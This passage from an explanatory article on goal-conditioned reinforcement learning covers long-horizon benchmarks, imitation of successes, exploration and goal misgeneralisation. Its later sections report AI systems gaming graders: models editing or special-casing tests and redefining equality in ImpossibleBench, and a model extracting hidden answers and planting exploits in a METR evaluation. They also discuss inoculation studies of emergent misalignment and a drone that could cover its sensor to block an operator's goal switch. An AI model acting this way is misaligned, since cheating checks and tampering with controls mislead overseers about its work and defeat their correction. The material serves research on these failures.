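Even a goal that mentions the vase helps only if the robot can deliver the box. Goal-conditioned agents still miss many goals that their designers stated correctly. An average success rate can also hide that an agent nearly always reaches some goals and never reaches others.

### Tasks that take thousands of steps

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a much harder benchmark than the robot-arm tasks of 2017, which take about 50 steps. Its longest task, walking a humanoid through a maze, takes about 3,000 steps, and its largest puzzle requires a robot arm to press up to 24 buttons. Agents learn offline (from a fixed record of past behaviour), and the record contains no rewards. They must then reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible. The score is the average success rate over five pairs of start and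 goal. Often an agent must combine pieces of different attempts, for instance by moving two blocks in one episode when every recorded attempt moves only one.

More data alone has not fixed failures on such tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion recorded steps for each of four of the hardest tasks, a thousand times the usual amount. They also removed other difficulties by giving the agents coordinates instead of images and by testing only goals that resembled the data. None of four standard methods, which included contrastive learning and plain imitation, solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely at arranging eight blocks. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, also failed to master that task after eight days of training. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects, so the way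 the data was collected probably did not cause the failures.

Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks. Because Q-learning relies on its own estimate for the next state, an error near the goal passes back to earlier states, and each step can add another. If the value is minus the number of steps to the goal, and every step adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the estimate is off by 0.1 ten steps from the goal and by 30 at 3,000 steps. A single wrong move in a maze may add only two steps to the path, so the agent will choose badly if the errors differ even slightly between actions.

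They tested this explanation on a simulated combination lock, a row of states with two actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start, so an agent that has learned the wrong action in even one state never opens the lock. They trained a standard deep Q-network and a version that added up the recorded rewards over 64 steps and estimated only the rewards after that. For a lock with 4,096 states, this shortens the chain of estimates from about 4,096 links to 64. As the locks grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the standard network's performance fell faster than the 64-step version's.

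The same change substantially improved results on the robot tasks. The best method, SHARSA, shortens the chain of estimates and simplifies what the policy has to learn. With such changes, agents trained on the same data solved the tasks or at least succeeded some of the time. Previously published methods had a success rate of zero on most of the goals. Long horizons have therefore become less of an obstacle since 2024, though these results required simulated data on a scale that few robot laboratories could collect. Deeper networks have also helped contrastive agents that gather their own data.

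Another way to shorten a task is to give the agent a series of nearer goals, but then it has to reach each one in a state from which it can continue to the next. *A tale of two goals* tested this with a simulated car that moves at constant speed and gets stuck if it hits a wall. An agent that could see only the next goal made it to 20% of the final goals, because it arrived at a junction too late to turn. Agents that could also see a later goal made it to every final goal.

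### Imitating successes when outcomes are random

Imitation avoids the chain of estimates. The program relabels each attempt with the goal it actually reached and trains the policy to copy the recorded actions. This works well when actions have predictable results, but chance can make a poor action look almost as good as a better one.

Suppose a robot can throw a ball in two ways, and the goal is the left bin. Throw A lands there 60% of the time and throw B 50%. If the robot tries each throw 100 times, it records 60 successes with A and 50 with B. A policy that copies the successes chooses A in 60/110 = 54.5% of cases, and its success rate is

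0.545 × 0.6 + 0.455 × 0.5 = 0.555

Choosing at random already gave 55%, and always choosing A would give 60%. For a single decision like this one, the gain from a round of imitation is

variance of the success rates ÷ average success rate = 0.05² / 0.55 = 0.0045

The gain is small because the two throws succeed at similar rates. If A always succeeded and B never did, the robot would learn to use only A after one round. A robot that learns from a fixed record gets only one round, but one that keeps collecting new attempts can improve gradually. Each round multiplies its odds of choosing A by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so after ten rounds it chooses A 86% of the time.

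Relabelling can even make a good policy worse, because it mixes together attempts at different goals. Suppose every ball that misses the left bin lands in the right one. Throw B is then the better choice for the right bin, since it lands there 50% of the time and throw A only 40%. A robot that already uses A for the left bin and B for the right cannot do better. But if it receives each goal 100 times, its record again contains 60 balls that landed on the left from throw A and 50 from throw B. Copying the throws that landed on the left lowers its success rate for the left bin from 60% to 55.5%, and copying those that landed on the right lowers its success rate for the right bin from 50% to 45.6%.

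In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) found through mathematical analysis that existing versions of such methods do not necessarily improve the policy, but that a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions. Imitating successes is still common. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) cites its use in fine-tuning language models on reasoning that led to correct answers and in training robots on attempts that a success detector classified as successful.

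Relabelling also discards what a failed attempt shows about the original goal. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, therefore use each attempt twice. Their agent learns that its actions were good for reaching a state it did reach, then adjusts its estimate of how well they serve the original goal according to how close it finished. They measure closeness with a separate network trained to distinguish states within a few steps of each other from states further apart or from different attempts. The agent chooses the action with the highest estimated chance of success. In the ball example, misses would lower each throw's estimated chance of success, and the robot could settle on A instead of copying both.

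Zhang and colleagues tested a related problem by training agents to move right before giving them goals in every direction. Plain imitation, weighted imitation and a deep Q-network with hindsight relabelling never recovered from this bias, because each trip to the right counted as a success for some goal on the right. The agent with negative feedback and a contrastive agent both performed almost as well as they had without the bias. These results show that failures contain useful information, but the results are only indirect evidence about the effects of chance, because the error came from the agents' habits.

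Methods that assume predictable outcomes have another weakness, which Park and colleagues describe as optimism. Suppose the shortest route crosses a bridge that collapses nine times in ten. A method that treats any recorded crossing as repeatable will send the agent over it. In 2024, Park and colleagues considered it an open problem to handle chance correctly while still using the fact that long routes divide into shorter ones. Progress on this problem since then is harder to demonstrate than progress on long horizons.

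### Practice goals out of reach

An agent that gathers its own data needs goals to practise on, but its designer may not know which ones it can reach. Tarbouriech, Domingues and colleagues (2022) examined this problem in *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*, using the simulated pushing and pick-and-place tasks. They kept the test goals in a small square on the table but made the range of practice goals ten times as wide in both directions for pushing, and five times for pick-and-place, so only 1 practice goal in 100 fell within the test square for pushing, and 1 in 25 for pick-and-place.

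Agents using hindsight replay with randomly drawn goals learned less well under these conditions. They could still relabel their attempts with states they reached, but the attempts were less useful because the agents spent most of their time pursuing goals they could not reach. The proposed alternative trains several value networks and favours goals for which their estimates differ. The estimates should be similar for goals that are clearly easy or clearly hopeless, so a difference suggests a goal the agent is just learning to reach. This method improved learning in both tasks, especially with the wider range. A designer who makes the range too wide can therefore recover some of the loss without knowing which goals to remove.

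Tarbouriech and colleagues also worked out how much experience an agent needs in a small environment. To learn nearly the fastest route to every goal within L steps of the start, the number of steps of practice grows roughly as

L³SA / ε²

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the number of extra steps the user will accept. Their algorithm comes close to this figure, and in the worst case no algorithm can do much better, so doubling the distance can require eight times as much practice. The result assumes that the agent can return to the start whenever it likes. Without that ability, the necessary practice can be exponentially longer. A simulator can provide a reset at no cost, but a robot that has dropped its box behind a cupboard may need a person to fetch it.

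### Goals far from familiar states

A goal can be reachable but so far from anything the agent has visited that the network has learned nothing useful about it. This is why Swaminathan and colleagues give a contrastive agent's policy a direction instead. Their program keeps a pool of 512 recently visited states. Every 25 steps it draws 32 of them and selects the state z whose encoding best matches that of the final goal. The policy then receives

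d = (ψ(z) − ψ(s)) / ‖ψ(z) − ψ(s)‖

which is a direction of length one from the current state s towards z, together with the distance between the two encodings. After training, the program uses the real goal in place of z. The selection of z still depends on the unreliable encoding of the final goal, so nothing guarantees that z lies on the way there. But the policy at least practises with directions between states the network knows.

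The table shows the percentage of episodes in which agents reached their goals when they always took the action their policy ranked highest. Each percentage is an average over three training runs.

| Task | Goal as input | Direction as input |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, U-shaped maze | 44.8 | 59.4 |
| Ant, big maze | 26.0 | 33.3 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 19.8 | 15.6 |
| Ant, pushing a box out of its way | 43.8 | 45.8 |
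| Arm, easy pushing | 1.0 | 44.8 |
| Arm, hard pushing | 19.8 | 52.1 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Ant, moving a ball to a target | 24.0 | 11.5 |

The gains on pushing are large, although standard contrastive learning did worse on the hard version than in its original tests. Swaminathan and colleagues traced that difference to where their software placed the goals. Several other differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Even with the new input, these agents missed their goals in about half or more of their attempts on most tasks.

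The direction is misleading in the ball task, where the goal is a position for the ball. Early in training the ant has rarely moved the ball, so the network has little experience to help it distinguish the ball's movements from the ant's, and the direction mostly reflects the ant's own position. Standard contrastive learning does better because its policy receives the target coordinates instead of a direction.

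Simply giving the policy the coordinates of a nearer state was less successful, and often did worse than standard contrastive learning on the pushing tasks. The policy trained on nearby coordinates but received distant ones in the test.

Agents can also learn about unfamiliar goals after a change if training continues. Zhang and colleagues gave agents goals in one of four connected rooms for 20,000 episodes, then moved all the goals to the opposite room. Every method got worse immediately after the move, so none transferred fully to the new room. With more training, the agent with negative feedback returned to its earlier level, while the deep Q-network and the contrastive agent adapted but finished further from their goals.

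### Where failed attempts end up

A success rate does not show what an agent does when it fails. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, traced every failure in small grids where moves have predictable results. The agent chooses the next square with the highest estimated value for the current goal, so for a given goal, each square always leads to the same next square. From any start, the agent eventually reaches the goal, reaches another square and stays there, or enters a loop.

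For example, take a row of six squares with the goal at square 6, and suppose the network has learned these values:

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The agent reaches the goal by moving right if it starts on square 3, 4 or 5. If it starts on square 2, it moves left because 0.7 is higher than 0.6, then pushes against the wall at square 1 indefinitely. One value that is too high makes the agent fail from two of its five possible starts. Dash calls square 1 a competing attractor, and squares 1 and 2 its basin.

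In the main experiment, on an open eight-by-eight grid, the average success rate was 44%, ranging from 26% to 67% over 20 training runs that differed only in their random seeds. With more practice on goals near the edge, which are harder, the average barely changed, to 46%, and the worst run reached only 15%. The next table sorts 7,760 pairs of a trained agent and a goal, including some from a larger grid, a grid with walls and another learning method.

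| Where the moves lead | Share of cases | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| To the goal from at least three-quarters of squares | 17.4% | 94.4% |
| Mostly to a single competing attractor | 54.1% | 7.3% |
| To several different places | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| A mixture of these patterns | 4.0% | 55.4% |

Dash also found a warning sign that is easy to compute, the share of squares next to the goal from which the agent steps onto it. If the share is zero, the agent can't reach the goal from any other square, since every route passes through one of those neighbours. A share of half or less counted as a warning that the agent would succeed from fewer than a quarter of starts. In the main experiment, 92% of these warnings were correct, and they flagged 93% of the goals with success rates that low. The sign can miss failures that begin further away. In the row of six squares, the agent steps onto the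 goal from its only neighbour, so there is no warning about square 1.

The high failure rates are weak evidence about larger systems, because these agents trained for only 500 episodes with one round of updates after each, and more training would probably remove many of the false attractors. The graph is practical only when a program can list every state. But getting stuck may be a wider problem. When Swaminathan and colleagues made their trained agents act at random for 10 steps in every 100, the agents with a direction as input reached their goals 9.1 percentage points more often on average. Random moves could free an agent from a loop, which would explain the gain. Agents with the goal as input gained only 0.1 points, however, so either loops were not their main problem or the agents soon fell back into them.

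### Whether a tuned reward would do better

With a good shaped reward, an agent would solve the combination lock easily. The designer could number the states from the start and use each number as that state's potential, without discounting. The right action then adds 1 to the usual reward of −1, for a total of 0. In state 50, the wrong action returns the agent to state 1 and earns −1 + 1 − 50 = −50. The agent can choose correctly from the immediate reward, so the length of the lock hardly matters. However, the designer has to know how far each state is from the goal, which is most of what the agent was supposed to learn. This may be reasonable for one lock, but for an agent that has to reach any place in a maze, the designer would need the distance between every pair of places.

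Designers often use straight-line distance instead, which works better in some tasks than in others. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, hindsight methods with a distance-based reward did well in an open space, where the shortest route is a straight line, but fell behind the agent with negative feedback in tasks that required navigating obstacles or rooms. The difference was clearest when agents observed a ring of laser distance readings instead of their position, because similar readings can come from places far apart.

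These rewards were simple formulas that nobody had tuned for each task, so they do not represent the best that reward design can do. Distance rewards also had mixed results in the earlier robot-arm experiments. An expert-tuned reward might well outperform explicit goals on a single task with a known route, especially if the designer can reward each stage. On the hardest OGBench tasks, Park and colleagues compared goal-reaching methods with one another, so their results do not show how well a carefully tuned reward would work with the same data.

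## Whether agents pursue the stated goal or something correlated with it

An agent can have the skill it needs, receive the right goal and still pursue something else. Suppose a warehouse robot receives a shelf number at the start of each episode, and in training a lamp always lights up above that shelf. A policy that uses the number and a policy that follows the lamp earn the same return in every episode, so the reward doesn't favour either. If the lamp is easier to recognise than the number, the robot will probably learn to follow the lamp. This error will become visible only when the lamp lights up above a shelf other than the one requested.

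Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In reward hacking, the unintended behaviour earns a high score, as circling did for OpenAI's boat, but the robot earns nothing at the wrong shelf. Although the robot's reward function was correct, no training episode distinguished between the two policies.

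### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, but in the test it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

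Langosco and colleagues then examined what the agent had learned instead. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. When the researchers let the agent walk through the end wall, the estimates were highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by them would have stopped there. This agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The value network had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to go right, although both were trained on the same reward.

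This agent had no goal input. It saw only the pixels on the screen and had to learn from the reward what mattered. Supplying the coin's position as a goal probably wouldn't have prevented the error, because in these training levels the goal would always have been the end of the level, and the network could have learned to move right without using the input.

### A goal stated in words

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case with an explicit goal. Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, had to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3, asking the user for any unknown values before giving the answer. Its prompt contained an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, and ten examples with exactly two unknowns each. Gopher asked the right questions when an expression had one or three unknowns. But given 6 + 2, which has no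 unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8.

The ten examples fit two goals: asking for whatever is missing, and asking at least one question before answering. The instruction ruled out the second goal, but the model acted in line with it anyway. Gopher is an old model that learned this task from its prompt, without any reward, so the case is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. Still, it shows that a goal stated in words may not determine what a model does when the examples also fit another goal.

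Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When paired with a partner that went the wrong way, the agent kept following and collected penalties. It had no goal input, but it observed its past rewards, so it had the information to notice the mistake. Its partners in training had always been right, so training did little to teach it to check.

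### What varied goals do

Training on many goals discourages an agent from ignoring the stated goal. If the warehouse has 20 equally likely shelves and no lamp, a robot that ignores the number finds the right shelf one time in 20, so training strongly favours using the number. Adding shelves doesn't solve the problem of the lamp, because the lamp moves with the goal and the robot can follow it instead of the number. The designer needs episodes in which the lamp and the number indicate different shelves.

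Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out how rare such episodes can be before training fails to correct the agent. Let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and its substitute require different behaviour, and scale the return in each level to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the substitute loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in these, so

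average loss in training ≤ α

With α = 0.01, a robot that always follows the lamp scores within 1% of the best possible score. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so it may well produce such a robot. If the lamp and the number nearly always disagree after training, the same robot can lose almost all of that score.

In one experiment, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, moving it off the dish in 1% of levels was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced the same kind of error. The required share of such levels therefore varies at least tenfold between simple games, and a designer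 can't look it up for a new task.

The range of variation matters too. Langosco and colleagues trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in one corner of a maze and gradually enlarged that region. The agents improved, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose using a program to find levels with high regret, where the agent's return falls far short of the best possible return, and training the agent on those more often. A level where the mouse runs to an empty corner has high regret, so the program selects more levels like it. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every version they tested worked when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a harder game with keys and chests, the program's estimates of the best possible return were poor, and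 one version did worse than ordinary training. The method also needs a correct reward in the rare levels and some way to generate them. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world never change during training, and a designer may not think to vary them.

An agent trained on different goals one after another can retain preferences from the earlier ones. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, then trained 96 of them on a second goal. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent: one score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often, and these predictions were correct for 90% of held-out pairs. Agents trained on a second goal still valued features of their first goal, even features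 that the second goal lacked.

Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A designer therefore can't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will follow. Neither group gave its agents a goal input. An agent that received its current goal at every step might distinguish the stated goal from the correlated one, but these experiments didn't test that.

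### Instructions and graders

An agent built on a language model receives a new goal in words for each task, such as fixing a bug or summarising a report. Few goal spaces are as large or varied, so the agent has good reason to use its instructions. However, its reward often comes from a grader, such as a program that runs tests on its code or another model that scores its answer. The instruction affects the reward only to the extent that the grader checks whether the agent followed it.

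Under the growth rule that Luo and colleagues used to predict wrong-drawer errors, training can reinforce cheating as much as honest solutions. Suppose that on a hard programming task, 2% of a model's attempts solve the problem honestly, 5% pass by hard-coding the expected outputs and 93% fail. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average score is 0.07. The log probabilities of honest and hard-coded solutions then both grow at a rate of 1 − 0.07 = 0.93, so the ratio of honest to hard-coded solutions stays at 2 to 5 as both replace failures. When hardly any failures remain, about 5/7 = 71% of attempts are hard-coded, even if every instruction forbade hard-coding.

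These figures are invented, and the same arithmetic favours honest work on tasks where honest solutions are more common at the start. Hard-coding is reward hacking, because the grader rewards something the designer doesn't want. But training can also produce the wrong goal when every score is correct. If following the instruction and passing the grader coincide in every training task, training doesn't determine which of them the model will pursue when they differ.

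Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, tested this with a language-model version of CoinRun. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A, so choosing A in training always earned a correct reward. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A 99% of the time and answered 26% correctly, about as well as guessing. After training on shuffled answers, the same model chose A 33% of the time and answered 67% correctly.

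Some of these models still worked out the right number but then chose A, even though that number was next to another letter. An automatic comparison of numbers detected this in 19% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, while a language model judge detected it in 66%. The true rate is uncertain, but by both measures it was far higher than after training on shuffled answers.

Larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, but Llama 3.1-8B did not, so size alone doesn't protect a model. Another 200 steps of training on shuffled answers restored some models, but two runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of questions from other subjects. These are small models, and few real training sets contain such a perfect correlation. Still, the experiment shows that changing the question every episode doesn't prevent the problem if the rewarded answers share some other feature.

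### Tests that contradict the instruction

Researchers can test whether a trained model follows its instructions or the grader by making the two conflict. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this with programming tasks from LiveCodeBench (short, self-contained problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to large existing projects). The one-off version changed the expected result of a single test so that it contradicted the written specification. The conflicting version added a test that contradicted an existing one. Both versions told the models to follow the specification and not to modify the tests. No honest solution can pass, so the pass rate measures how often a model cheats.

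GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected value, counted how often the test had called a function, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. The last three methods comply with the ban on editing tests but violate the specification.

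The wording of the instruction had a large effect on cheating rates. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. In a separate experiment, models could also end a task by flagging it for a human. The table shows cheating rates before and after each change.

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of a loose one | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% → 1% | over 85% → 33% |
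| Option to flag the task for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% |

These changes did not alter the models. A model that pursued only passing tests would have cheated under any wording, so the results suggest that the models had learned to respond to both the instruction and the tests. But one of the loose prompts asked the models only to write a function that met the specification and to leave the tests unmodified, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. Careful wording also does not always prevent cheating. GPT-5's 54% rate on SWE-bench was measured under a strict prompt, and the option to flag a task had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

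Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised honest passes from 80% to 83% and cheating from 33% to 38%, averaged over all the models. ImpossibleBench doesn't show what caused the cheating, because Zhong and colleagues did not train any models. Training on test results would be expected to produce this pattern, but a model could also have picked up such tricks from human code.

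An agent can pass an ordinary task honestly or by cheating, and how evaluators count the dishonest passes can determine the result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it.

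| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

All three estimates come from the same evaluation, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

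METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. Few of the tasks are long enough to support the higher figures. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 are designed to take 16 hours or more. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate of cheating. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

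### Changing the instruction during training

If training on a faulty grader teaches a model to disregard instructions, one remedy is to repair the grader. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) instead change the instruction to match what the grader rewards. During training, they ask for the unwanted behaviour, such as code that passes the given test and fails on everything else, and they remove the request when the model goes into use. A model that hard-codes an answer after such a request has followed its instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to hard-code answers when nobody asks. The method resembles hindsight relabelling, except that the new goal is an instruction that the answer obeys rather than a state that the agent reached.

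Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that all hard-coded the visible test. After training with two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit did not come just from using different prompts in training and testing. The method also helped with a case of misgeneralisation, in which Gemma 2B, a small model, learned to agree with wrong answers after training on mathematics conversations where the user's answer was always right. Telling the model during training to behave as if the user's solution was correct reduced this, but most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers changed "behave" to "respond".

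In these experiments, the researchers supplied the answers for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the model produces its own answers and can discover new exploits during training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two models exploited a loophole almost every time when the training prompt pointed it out and almost never once the researchers removed the hint. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found a weaker effect. Its model hacked the grader in 49.8% of answers in one setting without any countermeasure, and in 23% to 45% of answers across the evaluations with inoculation. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe the technique's commercial use in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

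*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes a related method, recontextualisation, in which the model writes an answer under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then trains on that answer under a prompt that permits misbehaviour. The first prompt should make hacks rarer, and the second should keep the model from learning to disobey from any hacks that remain. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead labels the prompt with the kind of evaluation, so that a model can learn how its behaviour should differ under weak and strong checks. The paper's two experiments were deliberately small.

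Inoculation attaches the unwanted behaviour to certain instructions without removing it. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues inoculated models that they trained on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The models behaved well by default, but a prompt as short as "You are evil" brought the bad behaviour back. Prompts about writing code also did so to some degree, including one that said the model wrote secure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found bad behaviour in inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 under a harmless system prompt, and *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warns that a paraphrase of the training prompt can trigger it. Designers want a goal-conditioned network to apply what it learned under one goal to similar goals, but here that ability spreads the unwanted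 behaviour to other prompts.

The designer also has to describe the unwanted behaviour before knowing which exploits the model will find. A general request may help. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) lists some known exploits, then asks the model to hack whenever it can and gives the reason that this will help its developers find weaknesses in their training tasks.

### Writing the instruction into the grader

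Rubrics address the mismatch by giving each task its own grading criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) weights each criterion, much as a goal weights measurements. A plain test of correctness is the special case with one criterion and a weight of 1. With more criteria, the reward can cover parts of the instruction that a single test leaves out. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss. It also describes a study in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with exact checks for closed ones worked better than using either alone.

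The weights can still reward cheating. For example, a designer might use three criteria to grade an ImpossibleBench task, in which a test contradicts the specification.

| Criterion | Weight | Honest code | Code that recognises the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the specification | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves the tests unchanged | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.5 | 0.7 |

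The dishonest code scores higher unless the specification has more weight than the tests. If the judge also misses the trick, as the vision-language judges of robot videos often did, the dishonest code scores the full 1.0.

Rubrics also can't make up for training tasks in which two goals always lead to the same answer. Mishra and colleagues could have added criteria requiring correct working and an answer that matched it. But because the right answer in training was always A, a model that solved every problem properly and then chose A regardless of its solution would have met them all.

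## What happens when the goal changes while the agent is acting

When an agent's goal can change during an episode, its actions may affect which goal it has next. It can then have a reason to prevent the change, hasten it or influence what the new goal will be. An agent whose goal is fixed for the whole episode has no such reason.

### A drone that can see the switch coming

Juliani's drone delivers packages until its charge falls below 30%, then only tries to recharge. We again assume that a full battery lasts 40 moves, or 2.5 percentage points per move, and that a delivery takes five moves. The drone has 30 steps left and a charge of 76%, and a station is four moves away.

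If the drone carries on delivering, it makes three deliveries before its charge drops to 28.5% on the 19th move. Under the rule, it must then go to the station, which is eight moves away by that point, and it has no time for a fourth delivery. Without the rule, the charge would have lasted for six deliveries. If the drone recharges first, which takes eight steps, it has time for four deliveries and the gauge stays above 30%. If it instead spends one step covering the battery sensor to freeze the reading, it can make five deliveries.

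| Plan | Deliveries if the goal never changed | Deliveries with the switch | Total reward with the switch, including charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on delivering | 6 | 3 | 10.15 |
| Recharge now | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cover the sensor | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A drone that plans as if its present goal were permanent compares the plans using the first column of figures. It carries on, expecting to make six deliveries, but makes only three. It has planned badly but has no reason to interfere with the rule.

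A drone that predicts the switch but still optimizes only for deliveries uses the second column, so it covers the sensor. This can be harmful, because the operator may have chosen 30% so that the drone returns with charge in reserve, and it would instead return almost empty. If the drone can't reach the sensor, it recharges early, which is harmless and may even suit the operator.

The last column adds up the rewards from both goals, again counting 0.1 for each percentage point of charge gained under the charging goal. Carrying on now earns 3 for deliveries and 7.15 for charge. This drone benefits from the switch because recharging earns nothing until the switch happens.

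### Agents that do and do not take future changes into account

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses such incentives with causal influence diagrams. A diagram has a square for each action, a diamond for each reward and a circle for everything else, including the state and the reward function in force at each step. Arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to one of its rewards, though such a path doesn't prove that the agent has a reason.

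A standard agent maximises reward from whichever function is in force at the time. In its diagram, a path runs from its first action to the next reward function and on to the next reward, so the agent may gain by changing the function. The drone that adds up both rewards is such an agent.

In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent should judge its predicted future by the reward function it has now. If gₜ is the goal at step t, then at step k the agent maximises

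r(sₖ₊₁; gₖ) + r(sₖ₊₂; gₖ) + …

instead of

r(sₖ₊₁; gₖ₊₁) + r(sₖ₊₂; gₖ₊₂) + …

The agent no longer gains anything directly by changing a later goal. But it may become time-inconsistent, meaning it makes a plan under one goal and abandons it under the next. Everitt and colleagues consider two ways the agent can deal with this.

One type of agent plans knowing that its later actions will serve a later goal. This leaves a longer path in the diagram. The agent's first action affects its next goal, which determines its next action, which changes the state, which the agent evaluates by its first goal. Under certain assumptions, the agent's only incentive to influence the next goal is to keep it the same as the present one. The other type plans as if it will keep choosing actions for its present goal. This removes the path, so the agent has no incentive to influence its goal.

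Everitt and colleagues illustrate this on a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a collection area. Each kind of object has a weight of 1 or −1, and the initial weights wrongly reward rocks and penalise diamonds. Stepping on a weight's tile reverses it, and visiting the user sets both weights correctly. An optimal standard agent sets both weights to 1 and collects everything. The agent that foresees changes to the weights stays away from the user and gathers rocks. The agent that ignores them neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it gathers diamonds as intended. These behaviours were deduced for optimal agents rather than observed in trained ones.

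The deductions assume that the goal doesn't directly affect the environment. Suppose the drone shows a red light when it seeks charge, and other drones give way when they see it. Even a drone that ignores future goal changes could then gain by triggering the switch to that goal, because the other drones would move out of its way.

Everitt and colleagues note that ignoring changes is the better design only if it matters more for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents than for the user to be able to change it.

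### How fixed goals in training hide the problem

A learning agent's incentives can depend on a single term in its training rule. After a move to state s′, Q-learning adds the estimated value of s′ to the reward. Using the value under the new goal trains a standard agent, while using the value under the old goal trains an agent that ignores the change. An agent that foresees changes needs a third estimate, of how well the old goal will be met while the agent pursues the new one.

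When every goal lasts for a whole episode, the old and new goals are the same and all three estimates are equal, so tests with fixed goals can't show which kind of agent the designer has built. The training also doesn't include any episode in which covering a gauge would prevent a switch. The claim that fixed goals hide the problem is an inference from how the training works, not an experimental finding.

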